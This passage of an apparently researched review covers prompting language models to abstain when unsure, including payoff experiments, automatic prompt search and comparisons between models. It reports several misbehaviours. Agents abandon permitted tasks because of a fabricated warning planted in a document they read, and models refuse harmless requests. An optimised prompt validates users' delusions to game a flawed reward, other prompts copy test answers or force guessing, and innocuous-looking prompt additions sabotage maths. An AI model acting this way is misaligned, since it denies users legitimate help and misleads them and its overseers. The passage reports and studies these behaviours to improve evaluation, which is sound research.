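| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.8 | 90% | 65% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | about 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | about 43% |

The paper's other rates imply the coverage in the last three rows.

If GPT-5 mini had been maximising its score, its coverage would have followed the fourth column. Instead, coverage depended most on whether abstaining earned any points. Announcing a reward of 0.2 points cut coverage by 16 percentage points, whereas introducing a penalty of 1 point, with no reward for abstaining, had cut it by only 3. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced coverage by only 4 more percentage points, although it lifted the break-even point from 60% to 90%.

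The size of the reward also made little difference to GPT-4o mini, whose coverage was 62% at 0.2 points and 61% at 0.8. This is because the model gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for most of its answers, including many wrong ones, so few answers lay between the two thresholds. The same explanation does not apply to GPT-5 mini, which used much more of the confidence scale.

GPT-5 mini answered about 69% of the questions whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 100, although at 100 it should have answered only when it was almost certain. A reward of 40 points for abstaining cut that share to about 43%, but the model should then have abstained on every question, since a right answer earned only 1 point.

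When the researchers multiplied all three ordinary payoffs by 100, an abstention again earned 40 points, but coverage returned to 68%. Whether GPT-5 mini abstains therefore seems to depend on how the reward for abstaining compares with the reward for a right answer, and only slightly on the penalty.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should make no difference, but with the full prompt, coverage ranged from 51% to 58% across four such scales. A difference of a few points between payoff schemes is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

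The announced payoffs led GPT-5 mini to abstain more, but it did not apply the threshold they implied. Answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 70%. With the full prompt on PopQA, about 64% of the answers it gave were right. It earned about 4,823 points, fewer than the 5,707 it would have earned by saying "I don't know" to all 14,267 questions.

A prompt writer who wants this model to abstain more should therefore try rewarding "I don't know" before increasing the penalty for an error. This advice may not apply to every model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a small Llama model, the norms improved J more than the reward for abstaining did.

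### Penalties that change almost nothing

Other researchers have told many more models that wrong answers would be heavily penalised, with almost no effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. They told the models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and score 0 for abstaining, and asked them to maximise their expected score.

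The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses about 9 points per question on average, while one that always abstains loses none. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others.

A penalty might fail to make a model abstain because the model has high confidence in all its answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by also asking for a numerical confidence, so that they could calculate whether the model's own estimate justified answering each question at the announced penalty. They gave ten models penalties from 0.1 to 100 points on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (still harder expert questions).

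Stated confidence and the rate of abstention changed little as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini answered or abstained as its own confidence called for on 26% of the questions. Across the ten models, this figure ranged from 12% to 62%.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to abstain, by applying the break-even rule to the confidences the models had stated. This raised every model's score on Humanity's Last Exam when penalties were high. They conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but do not act on it.

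That is only partly right for Humanity's Last Exam, where the models' stated confidence was itself inaccurate. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. All ten models scored below zero even with the rule applied for them, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

GPQA Diamond supports the conclusion better. There, GPT-5-mini's confidence was off by only about 9 points on average, but at high penalties its decisions matched that confidence on just 16% of the questions. Applying the rule afterwards raised the score from clearly negative to slightly above zero. On GSM8K, the rule had little room to improve scores because most of the models got nearly all the problems right.

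Abstention rates stayed almost the same when the researchers made the instruction more explicit. In this second version of the prompt, they told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to reply "ABSTAIN" to avoid the penalty if they were not confident enough.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, also varied the announced payoffs and found that models answered too readily when errors carried heavy penalties. The models did better when answering, estimating confidence and weighing the payoffs each had a separate prompt. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models also did better when they no longer had to do the last step themselves.

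### Why the studies differ

*I-CALM* agrees with these studies on penalties, since raising the penalty to 100 points did not change GPT-5 mini's coverage. But GPT-5 mini abstained on almost a third of the questions in that test and on 44% with the full prompt, whereas the models in the other studies hardly abstained. The choice of model cannot fully explain this difference, because Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini.

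The reward for abstaining probably has a large effect on whether a model abstains. In *I-CALM*, it had more influence than any other payoff, and Mohamadi et al. and Wang et al. both set it at zero. A model whose training gave no reward for abstaining may also treat zero points as failure. However, the reward isn't the only factor, since GPT-5 mini abstained on 15% of the PopQA questions even when the prompt offered no points for doing so.

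The prompts also differ in wording. *I-CALM* tells the model outright to say "I don't know" if it does not know. Both of Wang and colleagues' prompts, including the one that recommends abstaining, contain the sentence "Provide your best answer in your own words", which could act as an instruction to answer. *I-CALM* also asks for a best guess after each abstention, so the user still gets a possible answer.

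The type of question may also affect whether a model abstains. PopQA questions each ask for a single fact, and a model that lacks it has little else from which to work out an answer. A model can always work on a maths or science problem, and it usually reaches some answer, which then looks like a result. Multiple-choice questions also supply possible answers.

None of these studies varies the reward, the wording and the type of question separately, so how much each contributes to the difference is unknown. A simple start would be to repeat the test on GPQA Diamond with 0.4 points for abstaining and without the request for a best answer.

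Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that announcing a penalty does little when abstaining earns nothing. This is narrower than their conclusion that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. The experiment also provides little evidence about confidence targets. Wang and colleagues left the break-even confidence out of the prompt to test whether models would adapt without being given the rule. A model that fails to derive a 90% threshold from a penalty of 9 points might still follow an instruction to answer only when it is at least 90% sure, if its confidence estimates are reasonably accurate.

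## How does an automatic search for such instructions work?

A program generates candidate additions to the prompt, scores each one on test questions and keeps the best. The search can try many more ways of telling a model when to abstain than people cover when they write instructions by hand. The program only has to send text and read replies, so it works on closed models.

### The loop

1. The tester writes a seed prompt as a starting point, such as "Say 'I don't know' if you don't know the answer."
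2. The tester gathers questions with known answers, plus some that have no answer, and divides them into three sets. The program learns from the training set and compares candidates on the validation set. It never sees the test set.
3. The tester chooses an objective, which is the formula that turns graded replies into a score.
4. The model under test answers a few training questions with the current prompt.
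5. A second model reads the results and writes a new prompt.
6. The program scores the new prompt and decides whether to keep it. It then goes back to step 4, until it has used up its budget of queries.
7. The tester runs the seed prompt and the winning prompt on the test set and compares them.

*Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial for the DSPy programming toolkit, runs this kind of loop on a program that writes haiku. The objective checks, among other things, the syllable count and whether the poem names the season outright. GPT-5.4 expanded the smaller GPT-5.4-nano's one-sentence instruction ("Write a classical haiku given the provided inputs") into a long list of rules. The small model's score rose from 78.1% to 90.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 82.4% with the original instruction.

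### Three ways to generate and choose candidates

The simplest searches imitate evolution. In *EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), for example, GPT-4o rewrites a text in several ways and combines pieces of the best versions, and the highest-scoring version goes into the next round. The program sometimes accepts a lower-scoring version to avoid getting stuck. *EVOREFUSE* looks for harmless requests that a model refuses on safety grounds, such as one for a cake that could "explode with flavour". Its score is partly based on the probabilities that an open Llama model gives to the words of its reply. To use the method on a closed model, a tester could replace that part with the share of repeated requests that the model declines. In this kind of search, only the score guides the next round, and the rewriting model is not given the reason for a low score.

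MIPROv2, a widely used search program, first collects a stock of instructions and sets of worked examples, typically 18 of each. It then looks for the best combination, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose which one to try next.

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) differs from both in how it writes candidates and how it chooses which ones to build on. To write each new prompt, the program runs the current one on three training questions and gives a reflection model the prompt, the replies, the scores and written feedback on what went wrong. The reflection model proposes a revision, which the program tries on the same three questions. If the revision scores higher than the current prompt, the program scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to a pool. Otherwise, the program drops it.

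To choose the next parent, GEPA finds the candidates with the top score on each validation question. It discards any candidate if another scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those with the top score on more questions. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore be chosen as a parent if it does well on a few questions where the others do badly. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score.

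Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including maths, following precise instructions and answering questions from several documents. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 53.0% without tuning, 58.7% with MIPROv2 and 65.2% with GEPA. These scores are for questions that the searches had not used. More than two-fifths of GEPA's gain came from one task, HotpotQA, where the score rose from 38% to 69%. On three of the other tasks, the gain was 5 or 6 points.

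Keeping a varied pool of candidates seems to matter. On four of the tasks, the open model Qwen3 8B gained 12.4 points when the program used the varied pool, 6.1 when it always built on the best candidate so far, and 5.1 when it kept the top four.

Other users have had mixed results. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model improved from 85.2% to 90.8% on unseen maths problems after a search that used only 445 scored replies. The winning prompt told the model to output only the final answer in a box, so the gain may come more from formatting than from better maths. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a search that used about 8,000 scored replies found no prompt better than the starting one.

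### The loop with an abstention objective

None of Agrawal and colleagues' six tasks rewards abstention, so a tester has to adapt the loop. The tester would naturally start by running the forced-answer pass once on all the training and validation questions to separate those the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Unanswerable questions go in the second group.

GEPA needs a score for each reply, whereas J describes a whole set of replies. The tester can bridge the gap by giving a reply credit if the model answers a question it would get right or abstains on one it would get wrong, and by weighting the two groups so that they count equally. If w is the share of questions the model would get wrong, each correct abstention earns 1/(2w) and each correct decision to answer earns 1/(2(1 − w)). The average over the set is then

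average score = (error capture rate + correct-answer retention)/2 = (1 + J)/2

The written feedback is based on the same labels. When the model invents a birthday, the feedback is that it should have abstained, and when it declines a question it got right in the forced-answer pass, that it should have answered.

Some of GEPA's standard settings suit this objective badly. For example, GEPA instructs the reflection model to include all "niche and domain specific factual information about the task" in the new prompt. In a quiz, that information includes the answers to the training questions. A prompt that lists people's birthdays helps the model only with questions about those people, so the feedback should leave out the correct answers.

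Batches of three questions are also too small. If the two groups are equally large, one batch in four contains questions from only one group. When the model would get all three questions wrong, the instruction "always abstain" gets a perfect score, and the program then tests it on the validation set.

A prompt that always abstains is hard to remove from the pool. It has the top score on every question the model would get wrong, so another prompt can displace it only by abstaining on all of those too. A prompt that forbids abstention is equally hard to displace, because it has the top score on the other half of the questions. Neither is likely to be selected at the end, since both average 0.5, but the program may use much of its budget revising them. Larger batches with a fixed mix of questions would prevent some of this waste, and the tester can also exclude any prompt that abstains on almost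 all or almost none of the questions.

### Objectives that lead to "always refuse" or "never refuse"

A search exploits whatever its objective leaves out, so the choice of objective matters more here than when someone compares two hand-written prompts.

| Objective | Prompt with the best score |
|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | Never abstain |
| False-answer rate | Answer only the few surest questions |
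| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Always abstain |
| Abstention rate on unanswerable questions alone | Always abstain |
| Points, with a penalty for wrong answers | Depends on the penalty |
| J | Abstain on some questions, usually a middling share |
| False-answer rate at a fixed coverage | Abstain on the questions most likely to go wrong |

In the invented example of 1,000 questions, the best prompt depends heavily on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is below 0.2 points, the prompt that makes the model answer everything scores highest. Prompt A is best between 0.2 and 1 point, and the stricter prompt B between 1 and 5. Above 5 points, both score lower than a prompt that makes the model always abstain. A tester who sets a heavy penalty as a precaution may therefore get a useless prompt, especially if the questions are hard.

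A search for the highest J may only move the operating point. The program could avoid this by fixing the coverage through verbal confidence, as *I-CALM* does. This works only if the model's stated confidence is informative, and the search would then optimise the confidence scores as much as the decision to abstain.

### A search that removed abstention

In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) tuned prompts for GPT-4.1-mini, with accuracy as the objective, on maths problems stripped of the background needed to solve them. One set was multiple-choice (MMLU-Math) and the other required a worked answer (GSM8K).

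| | MMLU-Math: abstained | MMLU-Math: correct | GSM8K: abstained | GSM8K: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 57.4% | 24.8% | 94.6% | 1.1% |
| MIPROv2 | 4.9% | 45.5% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
| GEPA | 0.0% | 42.6% | 15.8% | 1.2% |

The scoring penalized wrong answers no more than abstentions, as in ordinary accuracy tests. On the multiple-choice problems, guessing raised accuracy because the answer options were still there. On GSM8K, GEPA raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, while the share of wrong answers rose from about 4% to 83%, assuming that every reply that was neither correct nor an abstention was wrong.

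Richter and colleagues also print a prompt that GEPA found for incomplete programming tasks, with an instruction to "infer the most likely expected behavior" from the conventions of coding tests. Where a task omits details of the input, the model is supposed to write functions that accept extra arguments and guess their meaning. GPT-4.1-mini had never abstained on these tasks, so the prompt could not reduce abstention, but an honest assistant should do the opposite with an incomplete request. The prompt also hardly improved the code, as the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 33.9% to 34.1%.

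### Searches that come close to optimising abstention

Few published searches optimise a closed model's prompt for abstention itself. In the closest example, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) used GEPA to find prompts that make Gemini 3 Flash challenge questions that rest on a false premise. They ran one search on false-premise questions alone and another that also included sound questions. Gemini also graded the replies and wrote the new prompts. One of their question sets, Cancer-Myth, contains questions about cancer, some based on a myth, that a language model wrote and experts checked.

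These are the results on 100 test questions of each kind, without any documents to consult:

| Prompt | False premises caught | Sound questions challenged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 29% | 0% | 29 points |
| Tuned on false premises only | 97% | 75% | 22 points |
| Tuned on both kinds | 50% | 3% | 47 points |

Searching on false premises alone made Gemini treat nearly every question as suspect. This produced a high score in the first column but lowered the difference, which is comparable to J. Including sound questions in the search raised the difference by 18 points, probably more than chance would explain with 200 questions. This is the best available sign that a search can improve targeting on a closed model.

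The result did not hold on a set of real search-engine queries, where Gemini missed about 16% of the false premises without tuning, 18% after tuning on false premises alone and 15% after tuning on both. The searches were also small. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen allowed 500 scored replies and up to 50 validation questions of each kind, enough for only a few complete evaluations.

Even the better prompt may help little in practice. The researchers estimated from 100 real chat questions that about 13% contain a false premise. Weighting the Cancer-Myth scores (maximum 5) by that share gives 4.63 for the untuned model, 2.86 for the prompt tuned on false premises and 4.65 for the prompt tuned on both false-premise and sound questions. The gain is only 0.02 because most questions are sound and the untuned model already handled those perfectly. A tester should therefore either use a validation set with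 the same mix of questions as real use or weight the score to match.

The main experiment of Richter and colleagues improved abstention less directly. Their search produces a checklist of what a request of a certain type should contain. In each trial, a writer model receives a vague request, the reference answer and the current checklist, and writes a fuller request. GPT-4.1-mini then tries to answer it, and GEPA revises the checklist to make more of those answers correct. A filter rejects requests that copy too much of the reference answer. For programming tasks, the resulting checklist covers details such as function names, return values and whether the function may change its input.

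The researchers then put the finished checklist in GPT-4.1-mini's system prompt, with a fixed instruction to compare each request against it and ask for anything missing. The model abstained more often on incomplete requests than it did without a system prompt or with the same instruction and an untuned guideline. It abstained less often on complete requests than on incomplete ones, so the increase was not just due to more caution on every request. The gains were largest for medical questions and programming, where the model had abstained on 2.1% and 0.0% of incomplete requests.

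The search identified what a complete request looks like, but it never rewarded abstention. A hand-written rule made an incomplete request a reason to abstain. Like a hand-written list of situations, this method should work well when information is missing from the request, but not when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

*HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to tune a prompt that makes Claude Haiku 4.5 check whether citations are real. The tuned prompt improved Haiku's performance on unseen citations, where it caught 74.6% of the fakes. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.0% with the untuned prompt, at a similar rate of false alarms. Detecting fake citations is a different task from admitting ignorance, but the comparison suggests that using a better model can help more than tuning the prompt.

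### Reading the winning prompt

The search produces ordinary text, so a tester can read it to see what the objective rewarded. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) demonstrates this with deliberately flawed objectives. One rewarded a model for confirming delusions, but only when the user tended to trust AI. The prompt that GEPA found explicitly instructed the model to check how the user had treated past advice, then debunk the belief for users who doubted AI and validate it for those who trusted AI.

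The things to look for in a prompt for abstention are blanket orders to decline, phrases that seem aimed at the grader, and facts about particular questions. The programming prompt from Richter and colleagues contains a clear example of such a fact, the exact number that one function must return for an input of 5. The reflection model had copied this number from a failed test.

A prompt's effect can be hard to predict from its text. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective, so that it searched for harmless-seeming additions that made GPT-5 Mini worse at contest maths. The winning prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, the model's score fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

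### Selection by luck

A search compares many candidates on the same limited set of questions, and the one that comes out on top is partly the luckiest. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 30% of questions under every candidate prompt, and the validation set has 200 questions. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.3 × 0.7/200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 points. Among 50 independent draws from a normal distribution, the most extreme in a given direction lies on average 2.25 standard errors from the mean. The best of 50 equally good prompts would therefore seem to have an error rate of about 23%, which is 7 points better than the truth.

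Real candidates are not independent, because they are rewrites of one another and all face the same questions. Luck that affects every candidate equally cannot change their order. What counts is d, the share of questions on which two candidates get different results. With n questions and 50 equally good candidates, the expected overstatement is roughly

2.25 × √(d/(2n))

Independent candidates with a 30% error rate would differ on 42% of the questions, which again gives an overstatement of 7 points. If they differ on only 10%, the overstatement falls to 3.6 points.

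| Validation questions | Overstatement, independent candidates | Overstatement, results differ on 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.6 points | 7.1 points |
| 200 | 7.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 800 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |

Adding questions helps more than testing fewer candidates. Cutting the search from 50 candidates to 10 would lower the independent figure for 200 questions only from 7.3 to 5.0 points.

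J is noisier than an error rate because each of its two parts uses only some of the questions. With 100 questions of each kind, the standard error of prompt A's J is about 0.06. If 50 prompts were all exactly as good as A and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would seem to have a J of about 0.53 instead of 0.40.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much the winning prompt's score is inflated in searches where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites scored higher on 600 held-out questions than the prompt they were meant to replace. In a preregistered study, the winning prompt's score on the selection questions was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. With 16 validation questions, the reported gains were too high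 by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2.

These errors mainly distort the reported results of a search and may do less harm to the prompt itself. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, including statistical tests, but over whole runs none produced better prompts than keeping whatever scored higher. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports a similar result from 12 searches for prompts that detect toxic text in several languages. On the test data, the best candidate in each pool scored on average 2.1 points higher than the one the program had returned. After a correction for luck, the difference was −0.1, so the candidates were practically equivalent.

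### Fresh questions and the cost of a search

Testing the winning prompt on questions that played no part in the search corrects for an inflated score. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) is a good example. After a search with 24 validation tasks, it compared the seed prompt and the winner on 500 tasks about topics that the program had never seen. The score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 new examples.

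The final test can have too few questions to measure the gain precisely. Hu and Tang found that using 64 unused questions removes the bias on average, but a single estimate of the gain is still off by about 6 points. If the two prompts get different results on 10% of the questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±4.4 points with 200 test questions and ±2 points with 900. A tester needs nearly 900 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points.

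The search can be cheap. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, tuning GPT-4.1 mini with GEPA on all six tasks cost $86. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 replies per task, most of them to score candidates on the validation set. The three-question trial keeps the number of replies down, because a revision that fails it uses only six, whereas scoring 50 candidates in full on 200 questions would take 10,000.

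Optimizing a prompt for abstention also requires the forced-answer pass and a grader for every reply. If the search uses 5,000 replies and the test runs 900 questions three times, once each with the seed prompt, the winning prompt and forced answers, the total is 7,700 replies and as many grading requests, which is affordable for short factual questions and a small model. Finding good questions is probably harder, because the tester needs well over a thousand with reliable answers, and the model should get a fair share of them wrong.

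Test questions also become less reliable when they are reused. If a tester sees a disappointing result, changes the objective and searches again, the old questions have influenced the new search, and the next result on them will be too favourable. Each new round of decisions therefore needs new test questions. So does a test on a different model, which may not respond to the winning prompt in the same way, or on an updated version of the same model.

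## How differently do models respond to the same instruction?

The same instruction can make one model usefully cautious and another useless. *I-CALM* offers the clearest comparison, because it told three models in one sentence that they could say "I don't know". These are the PopQA figures for that prompt and for one that simply asks for an answer.

| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
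|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, plain prompt | 97% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Coverage, with the instruction | 29% | 70% | 0.2% |
| False-answer rate, plain prompt | 53.3% | 44.4% | 68.3% |
| False-answer rate, with the instruction | 22.0% | 32.5% | 12.1% |
| Error capture rate | 0.877 | 0.470 | 1.000 |
| Correct-answer retention | 0.468 | 0.836 | 0.006 |
| J | 0.345 | 0.306 | 0.006 |

Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered only about 30 of the 14,267 questions, although it got roughly 31% of the full set right under the plain prompt. It would rank first if models were ranked only by false-answer rate.

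The other two models differ mostly in how readily they decline to answer. GPT-5 mini would have got about 48% of the questions right and Gemini about 57%, yet GPT-5 mini declined more than twice as many as Gemini. Fitting the copula to these figures gives a Refusal Index of about 0.58 for GPT-5 mini and 0.50 for Gemini, so they were similarly good at choosing which questions to decline.

*I-CALM* reports the same order on SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of 1,000 questions, with coverage of 16% for GPT-5 mini, 62% for Gemini and 0% for Llama. J was 0.10 for GPT-5 mini and 0.18 for Gemini, but this difference could be due to chance because GPT-5 mini knew so few of the answers.

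In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had the same problem with a slightly stricter sentence, which told models to answer only when they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They used it for 12 reasoning models but dropped it for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which abstained on more than 80% of the questions. Since GPT-5 mini reacted strongly to both sentences, a quirk in the wording of one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

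### The effort setting matters too

How a model responds also depends on how much it reasons before it answers. Zhao and colleagues gave four models the stricter sentence with reasoning switched off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5) and again with a modest amount of reasoning. The shares of right and wrong answers they report for 800 SimpleQA questions imply these rates:

| | Abstained, little or no reasoning | Abstained, with reasoning | False-answer rate, little or no reasoning | False-answer rate, with reasoning |
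|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 44% | 55% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 30% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 67% | 95% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47% | 64% | 92% | 91% |

Reasoning made the two Qwen models abstain more often, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained less often. Only GPT-5 became much more reliable on the questions it answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly answered more questions, with nearly the same error rate.

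More reasoning also had opposite effects on different models. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, from low to high, its wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points. About 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case, its reasoning about the year of an award went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Grok-3 mini's wrong answers fell by 4.4 points at high effort, and 93% of the errors it avoided became abstentions.

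Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's "I don't know" answers came from a very small reasoning budget, which ran out before the model had finished reasoning. When asked about the size of a bail bond set in 2006, it abstained with a budget of 256 tokens and gave a confident wrong answer with 512. A tester who sees many abstentions at a low budget may therefore be measuring interrupted reasoning more than what the model knows.

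### Current models under one prompt

AA-Omniscience gives every model the same instruction, so it offers the broadest comparison of current models. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis runs each one once. These are hallucination rates from October to December 2026:

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
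| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |

The two 4% figures come from the current results page of Artificial Analysis. The figures for Carbon at high effort, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from the firm's posts *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The figure for Fable 5.2 is calculated from its accuracy of 79% and its Net Score of 67, which imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right. Because the published numbers are rounded, the true share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

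When told that a wrong answer is worse than none, the Gemini models almost always abstain on questions they can't answer, while the Claude and GPT models still guess about half the time or more. This does not make Gemini the better choice for every use. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and Net Score of any model on the test. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a hallucination rate of only 8%, so a model can have a low rate without knowing much. These figures also don't show how many right answers the Gemini models withheld.

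How often a developer's models guess can change over time. When Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest guessing rate, 28%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high. Google's models went from nearly always guessing to rarely guessing in about a year. The questions have changed since the launch, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

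### Orders to be careful and orders to answer

General advice to be careful also affects some models more than others. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested it on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each of the 51 tasks had a clean version and one with a fabricated compliance warning in a document the agent would read. Over-abstention here means completing the clean version of a task but not the version with the false warning.

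| | Over-abstention, ordinary prompt | Over-abstention, cautious prompt | Clean tasks completed, ordinary and cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% and 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% and 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% and 71% |

Gemini was the hardest model to mislead under the ordinary prompt, but the easiest when the prompt told it to put restraint first. A model's behaviour without the instruction was therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour with it.

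The table understates how much the cautious prompt changed GPT-5.4's behavior. The prompt also made GPT-5.4 fail more of the clean tasks, and a task that an agent fails in its clean version cannot count as over-abstention. Among the tasks that each model could complete without the warning, the cautious prompt raised the share abandoned because of the warning from about 31% to 58% for GPT-5.4, from 22% to 72% for DeepSeek, and from 10% to 90% for Gemini. The models stay in the same order as in the table, but the gap between them is smaller.

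These agents had evidence to weigh, so their percentages would not apply to a model answering quiz questions from memory alone. But the experiment does show that telling a model to "be careful" can make it defer to any warning it reads, true or false.

Instructions can also make models less likely to admit ignorance. Many models that recognise that a country or drug is invented will still describe it if the system prompt forbids them to say "I don't know", though a few, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, continue to decline. Encouraging a model to try when it is unsure has much less effect than the ban. Templates for customer-service bots and similar products often contain a line such as "always answer the question". Someone who adds permission to abstain should look for such a line first, because models differ in which of two contradictory instructions they follow.

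### Does a prompt found for one model serve another?

There is little direct evidence on whether a prompt optimised to make one model abstain also works on another. The closest experiment involved forecasting, which also requires a model to judge how sure it should be. In June 2025, Wilson, a research engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, ran an automatic search for prompts that help models put probabilities on future events. A model that answered 50% every time would score zero, and the best possible score on the 230 test questions was 38.8.

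A search on GPT-4.1 raised its score from 15.0 with a hand-written control prompt to 21.5 with the best prompt found. Wilson then gave the two best prompts from that search to four other models. Both prompts beat the control on the other two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but did worse than it on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The results do not firmly establish that prompts carry over within a provider but not between providers. A separate search on DeepSeek-R1 found no prompt that beat the control, which scored 20.3 against 18.1 and 16.3 for the two best candidates, so that model may have had little to gain from any rewording. That leaves one Claude model as the only evidence of poor transfer between providers. Many of the differences were also within the margin of error, and Wilson calls the findings preliminary.

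*I-CALM* provides evidence that a general, hand-written prompt can work across models. With its full prompt, including the payoffs, confidence request and norms, coverage on PopQA was 56% for GPT-5 mini, 71% for Gemini and 45% for Llama, a far narrower spread than under the bare instruction. Llama's J rose from 0.006 to 0.49. The researchers also compared three versions of the prompt on five models and three question sets, and the full version had the highest J in 14 of the 15 combinations.

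The full prompt was usable on all three models, but it outperformed a simpler method, keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence, on only two. At equal coverage, the prompt's J was higher on Gemini (0.38 against 0.33) and Llama (0.49 against 0.28) but slightly lower on GPT-5 mini (0.44 against 0.48).

A prompt found by automatic search is probably less portable than this one, because the search keeps whatever works on the model under test, including phrases that correct a tendency other models lack. If GPT-5 mini already abstains too readily, for example, a search would favour wording that encourages it to answer, and that wording could make a model that guesses freely guess even more. Nobody appears to have tested this with abstention prompts. A modest experiment could do so by running the search separately on several models, then scoring every winning prompt on every model,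 with a forced-answer pass for each.

### Why models differ

Differences in knowledge explain little of why models decline questions at different rates when given the same instruction. GPT-5 mini and Gemini would have got similar shares of PopQA right if they had attempted every question, but one declined 71% of the questions and the other 30%.

There is better evidence that training matters. The strongest comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that open models abstained less after reasoning training. The large changes between versions of closed models also suggest this, because the test prompt stayed the same. Pan and colleagues found that a model's family helps predict its Refusal Index. But developers change the data, the rewards and the model's size together, so we cannot tell from comparing closed models which part of the training was responsible.

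A model's default caution has some influence on how it responds to the instruction, though the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini at low effort left about 37% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 28%, when the prompt did not mention abstention. These were also the two models that declined more than 80% when asked to answer only if sure. Without that instruction, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more than 70% of the questions incorrectly, so they declined fewer than 30%. With it, they abstained less excessively than the other two models. This suggests that the instruction adds to whatever caution a model already has.

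But GPT-5 mini at minimal effort answered 97% of PopQA questions under the plain prompt and only 29% once it had permission to abstain. In Xiao's test, the agent that was least likely to over-abstain at first became the most likely to do so. Testing a model without the added instruction therefore doesn't reliably show how it will respond to that instruction.

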